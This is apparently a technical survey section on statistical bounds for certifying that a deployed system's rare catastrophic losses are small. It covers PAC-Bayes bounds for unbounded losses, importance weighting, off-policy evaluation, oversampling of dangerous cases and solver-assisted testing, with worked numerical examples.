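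### Letting the tail constant fade out

In the standard sub-Gaussian bound, s multiplies the whole margin, so an operator who chooses a cautiously large s gets a wider margin at every sample size. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, found intervals in which the effect of s fades as n grows, until the width depends only on the true standard deviation σ and matches the normal approximation.

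Their method starts from the inequality

e^(u − u²/2) ≤ 1 + u + v³/3,

where v is −u if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Let u be t times the difference between a loss and the mean. The term u averages to zero, and the sub-Gaussian assumption limits the last term to a constant times s³t³. The proof can therefore use the squared deviations in the data where the standard proof uses s². After some work to remove the unknown mean from those squares, the margin for a one-sided bound is at most

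ln(1/δ)/(nt) + t(Q + s²H)/(2n) + s³t², for any t up to 1/(5s) fixed in advance,

where Q is the sum of squared deviations from the sample average and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 12 for n = 100,000. The best t shrinks as 1/√n in large samples, so the last term shrinks as 1/n and the first two dominate. In practice Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada choose t with a small pilot sample of about √n cases. A second construction, based on the same idea as GE-betting, supplies the exact width of the normal approximation in the limit.

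They tested the combined interval with s = 1. At 95% confidence, its average width relative to the standard sub-Gaussian interval was as follows.

| Data | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 0.25 | 64% | 47% |
| Normal, σ = 0.5 | 77% | 65% |
| Normal, σ = 1 | 118% | 112% |
| Two values, the rarer with probability 10%, σ = 0.6 | 84% | 73% |

The savings are substantial when s is two to four times too large. They all come from the first construction, because the second never gave the narrower interval in 450,000 trials.

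When catastrophes are rare, s is too large by a much bigger factor. An operator who knows only the range has to use s = 5,000, but σ is 10 if one case in a million is a catastrophe. After a clean test, the best fixed t gives a margin of about 9. The simple default rule for t gives a margin of about 96, because it relies on the low sample variance and makes s³t² very large. The variance term would become larger than the s³t² term only at around 10^17 cases.

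Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada also have a version that replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a known limit on any central moment of order above 2. It covers heavy-tailed data such as Student's t distributions. For catastrophes, a limit B on the third moment again restricts p to at most about B/M³.

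## PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with no fixed maximum

The uniform bounds described so far get looser as the set of models that training might have returned grows. PAC-Bayes bounds depend instead on how far training moved from a starting guess. Researchers developed them in the late 1990s for bounded losses and have since replaced the boundedness assumption with several others.

### A prior, a posterior and their divergence

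Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution Q₀ over models, called the *prior*. After training, the developer picks another distribution Q, the *posterior*, which may depend on the data in any way. For each new case, the system draws a model at random from Q. The bound is valid even if the prior is not a correct belief, though a badly chosen prior makes the bound wider.

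The margin grows with the *KL divergence* between the two distributions,

KL(Q‖Q₀) = E_Q[ln(Q(θ)/Q₀(θ))],

where θ is a model. The divergence is zero if Q equals Q₀. If Q is the prior restricted to a fraction w of its probability, the divergence is ln(1/w). Choosing one model from K equally likely ones therefore costs ln K, as in the union bound, and van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, calls the method a continuous version of the union bound. Seldin compares bounds for a whole class to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay on leaving for what they took.

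For a neural network, the prior and posterior are often both normal distributions. The prior is centred on weights w₀, the posterior is centred on the trained weights w, and every weight has the same standard deviation σ in both. The divergence is then ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). If training moves each of a million weights by a tenth of σ, the divergence is 5,000, the value used in the calculations below.

### The proof

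The proof starts from the *change-of-measure inequality*. For any function f of the model,

E_Q[f(θ)] ≤ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln E_Q₀[exp(f(θ))].

To prove it, we move the divergence to the left side, which then equals the average under Q of ln(exp(f) · Q₀/Q). The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at most the logarithm of the average under Q of exp(f) · Q₀/Q. Averaging under Q cancels the Q in the denominator, which leaves the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q₀.

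Now let R(θ) be the risk of a model and R̂(θ) its empirical risk, and set f = λ(R − R̂) for some λ > 0. The last term is then the logarithm of

G = E_Q₀[exp(λ(R(θ) − R̂(θ)))].

G depends on the sample but not on Q. By Markov's inequality, G is at most its expected value divided by δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the developer fixed the prior before drawing the sample, we can swap the averages over models and samples. This gives, for every posterior at once,

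E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ))/λ,

where Ψ(λ) = ln E_Q₀ E_S[exp(λ(R − R̂))] and E_S is the average over samples. Nothing so far requires a bounded loss. The range enters only when we need a limit on Ψ, the *exponential moment*. If losses lie between 0 and M, Hoeffding's lemma gives Ψ(λ) ≤ λ²M²/(8n).

The best λ depends on the divergence, which the developer learns only after training, but the proof requires λ to be fixed in advance. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that two earlier papers on unbounded losses overlooked this and optimized λ afterwards without adjusting the bound. They instead round the divergence up to a whole number between 1 and n, use the best λ for each number, and take a union bound over the n possibilities. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(en/δ), which is 15.5 in the running example.

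### Bounded losses

For bounded losses, a different choice of f avoids the problem. Let f be n · kl(R̂/M ‖ R/M), where kl is the relative entropy between two coins from Hoeffding's sharper form. Its exponential moment is at most 2√n, so with probability at least 1 − δ

kl(E_Q[R̂]/M ‖ E_Q[R]/M) ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The inequality kl(x‖q) ≥ 2(q − x)² turns this into the square-root form,

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + M√((KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

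Suppose the 100,000 cases in the running example are training data, and the models drawn from Q cause no catastrophes on them. If the divergence is 5,000, the margin is 1,583 with the square-root form and 489 with the kl form.

The failure probability δ hardly affects these figures, because the divergence is 5,000 and ln(2√n/δ) is 9.4. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the kl margin from 489 to 490, while halving the divergence lowers it from 489 to 248. On a clean record the kl margin is roughly M · KL/n, so the divergence replaces ln(1/δ) in the zero-catastrophe limit.

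The same divergence can give a useful bound on ordinary losses. If we apply the kl form to them separately, an observed average of 0.05 gives an upper limit of 0.15 on the expected loss. The limit on the catastrophe rate is 4.9%, which would be respectable for a classifier's error rate but is useless when M = 10,000.

Certifying a risk below 1 would require a tiny divergence. The kl form cannot do it, because the 2√n factor alone raises the certificate to 1.15 even when the divergence is zero. Olivier Catoni's version, with λ fixed in advance, lacks this factor but still requires a divergence of at most about 5. At that limit, the posterior could be the prior restricted to about one in 150 of its models, so training could do little more than discard bad models.

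Seldin describes a way to keep the divergence small. The developer trains m models, each on a random subset of r cases, tests each on the other n − r, and gives all m equal prior probability. The divergence is then at most ln m. With 100 models, r = 50,000 and no catastrophes in the tests, the kl form limits the expected loss from catastrophes to 2.7 if the developer picks one model and to 1.8 if the developer spreads the posterior evenly over all of them. Most of the improvement over 489 comes from holding out cases.

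### The empirical Bernstein form

Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, use the variance measured on the sample. They apply the change-of-measure argument twice, first to limit the true variance averaged over the posterior, then to limit the risk given that variance. The first step relies on the self-bounding property from Maurer and Pontil's proof. With C for the divergence plus a small logarithmic term, and losses between 0 and 1, the limit on the average variance is

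V̂ + (1 + c)√(V̂C/(2(n − 1))) + 2cC/(n − 1),

where V̂ is the posterior average of the sample variances and c is a constant slightly above 1. Writing V̄ for this limit, or 1/4 if that is smaller, the margin on the risk is

(1 + c)√((e − 2)V̄C/n),

as long as C/((e − 2)V̄) is at most n.

In the running example V̂ is nearly zero, but the last term of the variance limit is not. With Tolstikhin and Seldin's choice of c = 1.15, the limit on the standard deviation is 3,400 and the margin is 1,384. On a clean record their bound is about 2.8 times as wide as the kl form, however large n is, although they describe it as never much worse except in very small samples. They expect a gain over kl when the variance is below about 0.7 times the average loss, as in regression problems where every prediction is off by a similar amount. They find no advantage for yes/no losses, including catastrophe counts.

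### Assuming a limit on the exponential moment

If the loss has no maximum, a developer can assume a limit on Ψ directly. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) starts from a theorem of this kind that Pierre Alquier and colleagues proved in 2016. To use the theorem, the developer must know how large exp(λ(R − R̂)) is on average over both the samples and the prior.

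Averaging over the prior can make the margin very large, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few bad models. Suppose one in a million models under the prior causes a catastrophe in half of all cases, and the rest never cause one. Even with the exact value of Ψ and the best λ, the margin is at least 1,566, nearly what the square-root form gives from the range alone. Ψ does not depend on the posterior, so the margin stays this large even if training avoids every bad model. A prior over random network weights will usually include far more bad models than this.

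*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) weakens the assumption for each model. It requires a constant K with

E[exp(γ(E[X] − X))] ≤ exp(γ²K)

only for γ in a chosen interval, which may start above zero. Raising the lower end of the interval can reduce K considerably. For a loss of 10,000 that occurs once in a million cases, K must be about 50 if the interval starts at zero, but only about 1 if it starts at γ = 0.01. The developer still needs p to calculate either number.

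### A range that depends on the model

Maxime Haddouche and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let each model have its own largest loss κ(θ), which the developer must know for every model under the prior. This suits linear regression with bounded inputs, where the size of the weights limits the error. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to each model separately, then gives

Ψ(λ) ≤ ln E_Q₀[exp(λ²κ(θ)²/(8n))].

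Lemire Paquin and colleagues use a similar limit. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say that for bounded losses, the bounds by Haddouche and colleagues shrink more slowly with n than the standard ones.

If a model can cause a catastrophe on even one possible case, its κ is M, however small its catastrophe rate. If half of the models under the prior have an interlock that provably limits their loss to 1, the square-root margin falls by only about 0.1, from roughly 1,582, because the other half dominates the exponential average. Excluding the unprotected models from the prior reduces the margin to 0.16, but the posterior then cannot include them either, since the divergence would be infinite. A model-dependent range can therefore greatly reduce the margin, but only if the developer can prove in advance that every model under the prior is protected.

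### The Cramér transform

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also give a bound that uses more detailed knowledge of the tail. The developer must know a function ψ such that, for every model,

ln E[exp(t(risk − loss))] ≤ ψ(t)

over some range of positive t. With y = (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(en/δ))/n, the margin is the smallest value of (y + ψ(t))/t. This is the inverse of the *Cramér transform* of ψ, which gives the rate at which large deviations become unlikely. Casado and colleagues built PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses on the same transform in 2024. The bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues applies when the divergence is at most n.

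For a loss of M with probability p and 0 otherwise, the exact function is

ψ(t) = tpM + ln(1 − p + p · exp(−tM)).

As t grows, (y + ψ(t))/t approaches pM. For small p, it falls below pM only if y is less than about p. The margin is therefore pM, the expected catastrophe cost that the developer assumed. The data can improve on that assumption only when np, the number of catastrophes expected in the sample, exceeds the divergence plus 15.5, which is about 5,000 here.

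If the developer knows only a sub-Gaussian constant s, the margin is s√(2y). When p is one in a million, the best constant is about 1,900 and the margin is 602, although the true risk from catastrophes is 0.01. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) assume a sub-Gaussian loss in a PAC-Bayes bound for transformers that learn yes/no functions. They justify the assumption by showing that the loss is bounded. That argument is sound, but for a catastrophe loss it again gives M/2 as the constant. They also estimate the constant from data and find it small. Estimating it from a record without catastrophes would repeat the plug-in error.

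### Finite moments

A limit on the second moment requires less knowledge of the tail. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) proves a bound for nonnegative losses with the margin

(KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ))/(nλ) + λS/2,

where S limits the expected squared loss of every model and the developer fixes λ in advance. The proof combines the change-of-measure argument with the one-sided inequality behind the second-moment bound for a single model. With S = 100 and the best λ, the margin is 3.2, up from 0.077 for a single model. If the developer knows M, the direct limit S/M = 0.01 is again far lower. If nobody knows M, the assumption by itself limits each model's risk only to √S = 10, and the bound is a real improvement.

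Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues need the second moment only on average over the posterior, so bad models that training avoided no longer matter. Their margin is

(2/√6)√(σ²(KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(ξ/δ))/n),

where σ² is the average squared loss on the sample plus twice the true second moment plus 1, and ξ depends on n. As stated, it applies only when σ² times the divergence is at most n. Here that product is about a million, so the theorem falls back on the largest possible risk. The developer can set a higher cut-off in advance, at the price of a slightly larger logarithm, and the margin is then 2.6. But the direct limit S/M holds for the posterior average too, and it is still 0.01.

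The table compares these margins, assuming that every model has a catastrophe rate of one in a million and the divergence is 5,000.

| What the developer knows | Margin at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Range M, square-root form | 1,583 |
| Best sub-Gaussian constant | 602 |
| Range M, kl form | 489 |
| Second moment of every model | 3.2 |
| Second moment averaged over the posterior | 2.6 |
| Exact Cramér transform | 0.01 |

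Some bounds for losses with finite moments use divergences other than KL. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out that one family, by Alquier and Benjamin Guedj, uses central moments, which can be much smaller than raw ones, but has a penalty proportional to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). The χ² divergence in their second-moment bound is an even bigger obstacle, because it is at least exp(KL) − 1. If the KL divergence is 5,000, the χ² divergence has more than 2,000 digits.

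*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) covers losses with infinite variance. It limits the expected gap between risk and empirical risk by

2^(1/q) · n^(−(1 − 1/q)) · M_q · V,

where q is between 1 and 2, V measures how strongly the trained model depends on the data, and M_q limits the q-th root of every model's q-th central moment. At q = 1.5 and a catastrophe rate of one in a million, M_q is about 1, and the bound is 0.034 times V. Calculating M_q again requires p, and because the result concerns an average over samples, it is not a certificate for the sample the developer has.

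### Deploying a single model

Most developers deploy one fixed model instead of drawing a new one for each case. Concentrating Q on a single set of weights makes its divergence from a continuous prior infinite. In *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) show that the standard PAC-Bayes bound can be infinite for every prior even in a problem as simple as estimating the mean of a normal distribution by the sample average. They split the data into blocks and measure how much each block alone reveals about the trained model, which gives finite divergences. However, their bounds limit only the expected gap. They prove that a high-probability version with a logarithmic dependence on δ and a reasonably fast rate is impossible in general.

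Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the risk of the single model at the centre of the posterior, instead of random models drawn from it. Switching to this model changes both the risk and the empirical risk, and the exact penalty for switching is the difference between the two changes. They bound this penalty for losses that vary smoothly with the model's output, which excludes a catastrophe loss that jumps at some threshold.

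### Bounds that hold throughout training

A developer may also want to add data until the bound is good enough. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, allow this by giving each model its own wealth process, like the gambler's wealth in testing by betting. Each process is a *supermartingale*, meaning it cannot grow on average, and starts at 1. The average of these processes under the prior is also a supermartingale. The proof can therefore use Ville's inequality instead of Markov's, so the bound holds for every sample size and every posterior at once, and the posterior can change as data arrive.

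For losses between 0 and M, the margin after t cases is

λM²/8 + (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ))/(λt).

With λ chosen for 100,000 cases, the margin after 100,000 cases is 1,582, no wider than for a fixed sample size. If the divergence stays at 5,000, the margin falls to 870 after a million cases, compared with 500 for a λ chosen for a million. Chugg and colleagues also give a bound for unbounded losses with a finite second moment, but using it for catastrophes requires the same assumption about p.

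Their framework includes a betting bound by Jang and colleagues, which uses the best constant stake in hindsight for each model and adds a logarithmic term of 6.9. If all recorded losses are zero, the margin is 489, the same as for the kl form. Betting gave the best possible certificate for a single model, but a better concentration argument barely improves the bound when the divergence is 5,000.

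Chugg and colleagues consider a union bound over all sample sizes too loose. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reply that it loosens PAC-Bayes bounds only slightly, and that supermartingales are mainly useful when cases depend on earlier ones. The union bound adds 2 ln(πn/√6), or 23.5 at n = 100,000, to the logarithm. With a divergence of 5,000, this raises the kl margin from 489 to 491. For a single model tested on fresh cases with no catastrophes, it would raise the limit on the expected cost of catastrophes from 0.30 to 2.65, so the supermartingale is well worth using there.

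## Test cases drawn or weighted differently from deployment

All of these bounds assume that the sample comes from the deployment distribution, but often it doesn't. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri give the example of a lender that has default records only for customers who received credit.

If the tester knows how the two distributions differ, weighting can correct for it. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in deployment and Q(x) its probability in the sample. The *importance weight* is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and

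Σ Q(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σ P(x) · loss(x) = risk.

The average weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk. But if the largest weight is W, weighted losses can reach WM. With W = 5, Hoeffding's margin in the running example rises from 38.7 to 194.

The zero-catastrophe limit also becomes W times larger. Suppose catastrophes happen only in cases with a weight of 5. These cases appear in the sample at a fifth of their deployment rate, so a system with 15 catastrophes per 100,000 deployment cases has a 5% chance of showing none in the test. This raises the limit from 0.30 to 1.5.

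Class weights affect the range in the same way. If hazards make up 1% of cases and a developer wants them to count as much as all other cases together, each hazard gets a weight of about 50, and the range grows 50-fold.

Instead of weighting cases, a tester can keep each one with probability w/W and discard the rest. The kept cases follow the deployment distribution, so binomial tail inversion applies to them directly. Cortes and colleagues call this method wasteful because it keeps only one case in W on average. For a clean record, however, discarding cases does not loosen the limit. With W = 5, about 20,000 of the 100,000 cases remain, and they give the same limit of 1.5.

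### The second moment of the weights

The largest weight may belong to very few cases. Cortes and colleagues therefore use the average squared weight,

d₂ = E_Q[w²] = Σ P(x)²/Q(x).

This is the exponential of a *Rényi divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It equals 1 when they are identical, and the variance of the weights is d₂ − 1. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

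risk ≤ weighted average loss + √(2d₂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2W ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to the weighted losses. No loss exceeds 1, so the second moment of a weighted loss is at most d₂. W appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this matters. A trial gives a new treatment to one patient in five, except in a small high-risk group, where only one in 1,000 receives it. To estimate what would happen if everyone received the treatment, the weights must be 5 for most treated patients and 1,000 for those in the high-risk group. If that group makes up 0.1% of patients, d₂ is about 6. With 100,000 patients and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9, which is strictly vacuous, while the second-moment bound's is 0.039. Weighted losses are never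 negative, so the one-sided second-moment bound from earlier also applies. It has no W term, and its margin is 0.019.

Some dependence on d₂ is unavoidable. Cortes and colleagues prove that if a class contains a model whose loss is always 1, then for large enough n there is at least a fixed probability that some model's weighted average is wrong by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)).

A small d₂ is much less reassuring when M is large, because both terms of the margin grow in proportion to M. Even with d₂ = 1, the first term is 77 in the running example, twice Hoeffding's margin, because the proof allows every loss to equal M. A more general version of the theorem also uses the risk. At one extreme, it limits the variance of a weighted loss to WM times the risk. Solving for the risk after a test with no losses then gives about 3.2 times WM ln(1/δ)/n, so the bound again grows with M rather than M²,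 but it depends once more on the largest weight, W.

The trial shows why W reappears. Among its 100,000 patients, the expected number who are high-risk and receive the treatment is 0.1. If the treatment were catastrophic for all high-risk patients, giving it to everyone would have a risk of 10, yet about 90% of such trials would record no catastrophe.

### When the second moment is infinite

For continuous data, the weights often have no maximum. If P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, d₂ is finite only when σ_Q is above σ_P/√2, or about 0.71σ_P. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this threshold by training classifiers with importance weights on mixtures of normal distributions. The error fell quickly as the training set grew when σ_Q was 0.75σ_P, but it was still close to 50% with 5,000 training cases when σ_Q was 0.3σ_P.

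The failure happens because a narrow sample contains very few cases from the tails, and those few get very large weights. If σ_Q is 1 and σ_P is 10, the most extreme of n cases has a weight of order n^0.99, almost as large as n, the expected sum of all the weights. A different problem arises if the sample is centred far from the deployment cases. Nearly all the weights are then close to zero, so the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite can both be near zero. A tester who looked only at the weighted catastrophe rate would conclude that any system was safe.

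When the weights are unbounded but d₂ is finite, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound for whole classes of models, with a margin that shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). *Relative deviation learning bounds and generalization with unbounded loss functions* (Greenberg, 2019) gives detailed proofs of two-sided bounds under a limit on a moment of the loss. When the variance is infinite, Aminian's one-sided bound for a nonnegative loss still depends on ln(1/δ) if the tester can limit a moment of order slightly above 1. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) expect polynomial bounds such as Chebyshev's at best when the variance is infinite, which is too pessimistic for an upper limit on a nonnegative loss.

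### Evaluating a new policy on another policy's data

Weighting is especially useful when trying out a new policy would be dangerous. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. For each step of a recorded episode, it divides the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the old policy would. The episode's weight is the product of these ratios, so the largest weight can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

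Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how badly this affects standard bounds. They used 100,000 episodes of a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. A ratio of nearly 3 at each of 20 steps allows a weighted return of over a billion, but the largest they observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. They calculated the following 95% lower limits on the new policy's expected return.

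| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (based on Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz) | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The last method replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c, which can only lower the expected value. A lower limit on the mean of the truncated returns is therefore also a lower limit on the true mean, and the range of the truncated returns is c instead of a billion. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the limit from the rest. The best threshold here was around 100.

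Truncation does not give a valid upper limit on a loss, because it lowers the largest losses, which are the ones that matter. An operator could instead compute a lower limit on a reward defined as M minus the loss, but almost every reward would be close to M, so any variation in the weights would be multiplied by M. With d₂ = 2 and n = 100,000, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 32 even if the new policy were harmless.

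The weights also correct only for differences in how the two policies choose actions. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a causal conclusion requires further assumptions about the recorded data. For example, if doctors chose treatments partly based on something they didn't record, the weights can't correct for it.

### Betting on weighted rewards

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applied betting to this problem and found tight intervals in practice, but did not explain their width theoretically. Waudby-Smith and colleagues then removed the need to know the largest weight and allowed the old policy to change during data collection.

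For a lower limit, the gambler tests whether the expected weighted reward could be as low as ν. A weighted reward Y multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 − b + bY/ν, with b between 0 and 1.

Since Y is never negative, the wealth is never negative either, however large Y can be. An upper limit on a loss requires bets that Y will be *small*, and the stakes of those bets must again be capped, now with WM in place of M.

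Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, bounded the gap between such a lower limit and the true value when rewards have no maximum, but their constants are large. At n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, their general theorem bounds the gap at 24σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted reward. A second theorem for large samples lowers this to about 7σ/√n, compared with 1.64σ/√n from the normal approximation.

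They also tested the method for choosing among 48 policies, computing a lower limit for each and picking the policy with the highest. The table shows the average percentage improvement over a policy trained without a penalty for uncertainty. Logarithmic smoothing is an earlier method that dampens large weighted rewards.

| Data set | Share of data used | Logarithmic smoothing | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
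|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 1% | 34.9 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| PenDigits | 100% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| SatImage | 1% | 30.9 | 33.8 | 36.1 |
| SatImage | 100% | 17.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| JPVowel | 1% | 40.6 | 44.6 | 44.5 |
| JPVowel | 100% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Across nine settings, including the runs with 10% of the data, betting had the highest average in five and was statistically indistinguishable from the best in the other four. Its advantage over empirical Bernstein is modest, and the experiment measures the quality of the chosen policy rather than the width of the bound.

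Two more papers replace older bounds with betting. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses it instead of an empirical Bernstein lower bound and describes it as often tighter for skewed weighted data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, divides the weighted scores by the largest weight and applies betting to the result. Unlike with Hoeffding's inequality, the largest weight then doesn't multiply the whole margin. But when a test finds no catastrophes, the upper limit from this method is still at least W times the ordinary zero-catastrophe limit.

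If the old policy never takes an action that the new one would take, reweighting cannot make up for the missing data. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, assign the worst outcome to such cases, which keeps the estimate finite and steers learning towards policies that resemble the old one. With M = 10,000, doing this for one case in 1,000 adds 10 to the risk. Their method also covers measures such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, but the error in that average can be as large as 20 times the range times the error in the estimated distribution.

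### One weighted bound or one bound per class

In classification, the weights are often costs. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) shows that optimizing several common performance measures reduces to classification with a separate cost for each combination of prediction and true label.

Suppose hazards make up a known 1% of cases, a missed hazard costs 10,000, a false alarm costs 1 and correct predictions cost nothing. Then

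risk = 0.01 × 10,000 × miss rate + 0.99 × false-alarm rate.

The tester can bound the average cost directly, or bound the two rates separately and add the weighted results. A random test of 100,000 cases contains about 1,000 hazards. If the system misses none of them, Hoeffding's inequality for the average cost has a margin of 38.7. Applying it to each class separately, with nearly all of δ allotted to the hazards, reduces the total margin to 3.9. The margin shrinks because the miss rate has a range of 1 and its weight is only 100, the factor of 10,000 times the 1% share of hazards. Using binomial tail inversion for the hazards reduces the total margin to 0.31.

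Separating the classes helps most when they differ greatly in both cost and frequency. The tester has to know each class's share of deployment cases, which isn't necessary when bounding the average cost of randomly drawn cases. If the tester knew only that hazards make up at most 2% of cases, the hazard part of the bound would double.

### Oversampling dangerous cases

The same weights can make a test more informative if dangerous cases get *small* ones. Suppose all catastrophes lie in a region with 1% of deployment cases, and the operator draws half of the tests from it. Cases in the region are 50 times as common in the test as in deployment, so their weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a catastrophe's weighted cost is 200. After 100,000 clean cases, the zero-catastrophe limit is

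200 × ln(1/0.05)/100,000 ≈ 0.006.

To match the ordinary limit of 0.30, the operator would need only 2,000 cases.

Cases outside the region get a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If a catastrophe can happen there after all, this weight nearly doubles its loss, from 10,000 to 19,800.

| Test of 100,000 cases | Where a catastrophe can happen | Largest weighted cost | Zero-catastrophe limit |
|---|---|---|---|
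| Drawn as in deployment | Anywhere | 10,000 | 0.30 |
| Half from the region | Only in the region | 200 | 0.006 |
| Half from the region | Anywhere | 19,800 | 0.59 |

Every sampling plan has this trade-off because the weights average 1 over the test distribution, so some cases must have a weight of at least 1. Oversampling can lower the limit only if the operator has strong evidence from another source that rules out catastrophes in those cases. A catastrophe rate of one in a million outside the region would add about 0.01 to the risk, more than the 0.006 that the test cannot rule out inside it.

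The choice of bound still matters, because Hoeffding's inequality for the weighted losses gives a margin of 0.77 on this test, which is far below 38.7 but about 130 times the zero-catastrophe limit.

### Certifying a set of starting conditions

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses oversampling to check whether a control system behaves safely from a given set of starting conditions. The method first learns where failures are likely by running simulations near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe starts. It then draws a share α of the test cases from that region and the rest from the deployment distribution. Every case is therefore at least 1 − α times as likely in the test as in deployment, so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). The bound is valid even if the learned region misses some failures.

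In one experiment, a simulated car had to brake behind another. Its starting states were considered safe on the assumption that it would brake hard, but it braked more gently and crashed from 0.845% of them. With n samples, the weighted estimate's error shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial bound on ordinary samples. In another experiment, with a simulated quadrotor and a million samples, the true failure rate was about 0.0137. The weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, so weighting removed most of the gap between the bound and the true rate.

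Failures were common in both experiments. If a test contains none, the method's empirical Bernstein bound consists only of its range term, 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(1 − α)(n − 1)). With α = 0.5 in the running example, this limits the expected loss from catastrophes to 1.72, compared with 0.30 from an ordinary test and the binomial bound. The mixture's bound allows for failures outside the learned region. To get the limit of 0.006, the operator has to assume there are none there and justify that assumption separately.

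### Proving most of a program safe

For some software, a proof can provide the justification. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) combine sampling with an automated solver that can prove how a program behaves on a whole region of inputs. Their method, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the program's branches. It repeatedly chooses between running more samples in a region and running the solver on it, depending on which is likely to reduce uncertainty more relative to the computation required.

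In the DiSE example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. Smaller inputs make up 99.43% of all inputs, and the solver proves them safe in a single call. The condition that triggers the fault may be too complicated for the solver, so DiSE samples only from the remaining 0.57%. Each of these samples is about 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

If the unproved inputs have total probability h, certifying a failure rate of at most τ at 95% confidence takes about 3h/τ runs on those inputs without a failure. Ray and Thakkar apply this to a rate of one in a billion.

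| Share of inputs left unproved | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | None |

These figures use the fixed-n bound. DiSE needs somewhat more runs, because its stopping point depends on the results and it divides δ among the regions. In the running example, a proof covering 99% of inputs would let the operator run all 100,000 tests on the remaining 1% and lower the zero-catastrophe limit to 0.003.

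In the experiments, the combination helped much more on some programs than on others. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 programs from a software-verification competition, while a method that used only the solver found it for 51. Plain sampling never gave an exact answer, but its median margin was 0.0005, compared with 0.0030 for DiSE, and its interval was narrower than DiSE's on 62 of the programs.

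DiSE currently handles deterministic programs with integer inputs and fairly simple arithmetic. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the input distribution exactly. The competition programs came without a distribution, so Ray and Thakkar supplied one that favours small numbers. If the unproved inputs were ten times as common in deployment as the operator assumed, the true limit on the failure rate would be ten times as high, and no number of clean runs on those inputs would reveal the error.

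## Checking a certificate before relying on it

Most mistakes that can invalidate a certificate, such as testing on the wrong input distribution, don't show up in the test results. Anyone relying on the certificate has to look for them in the test plan, the sampling records and the grading. In the running example, the certificate bounds the catastrophe rate by 3 in 100,000 and the risk by 0.36.

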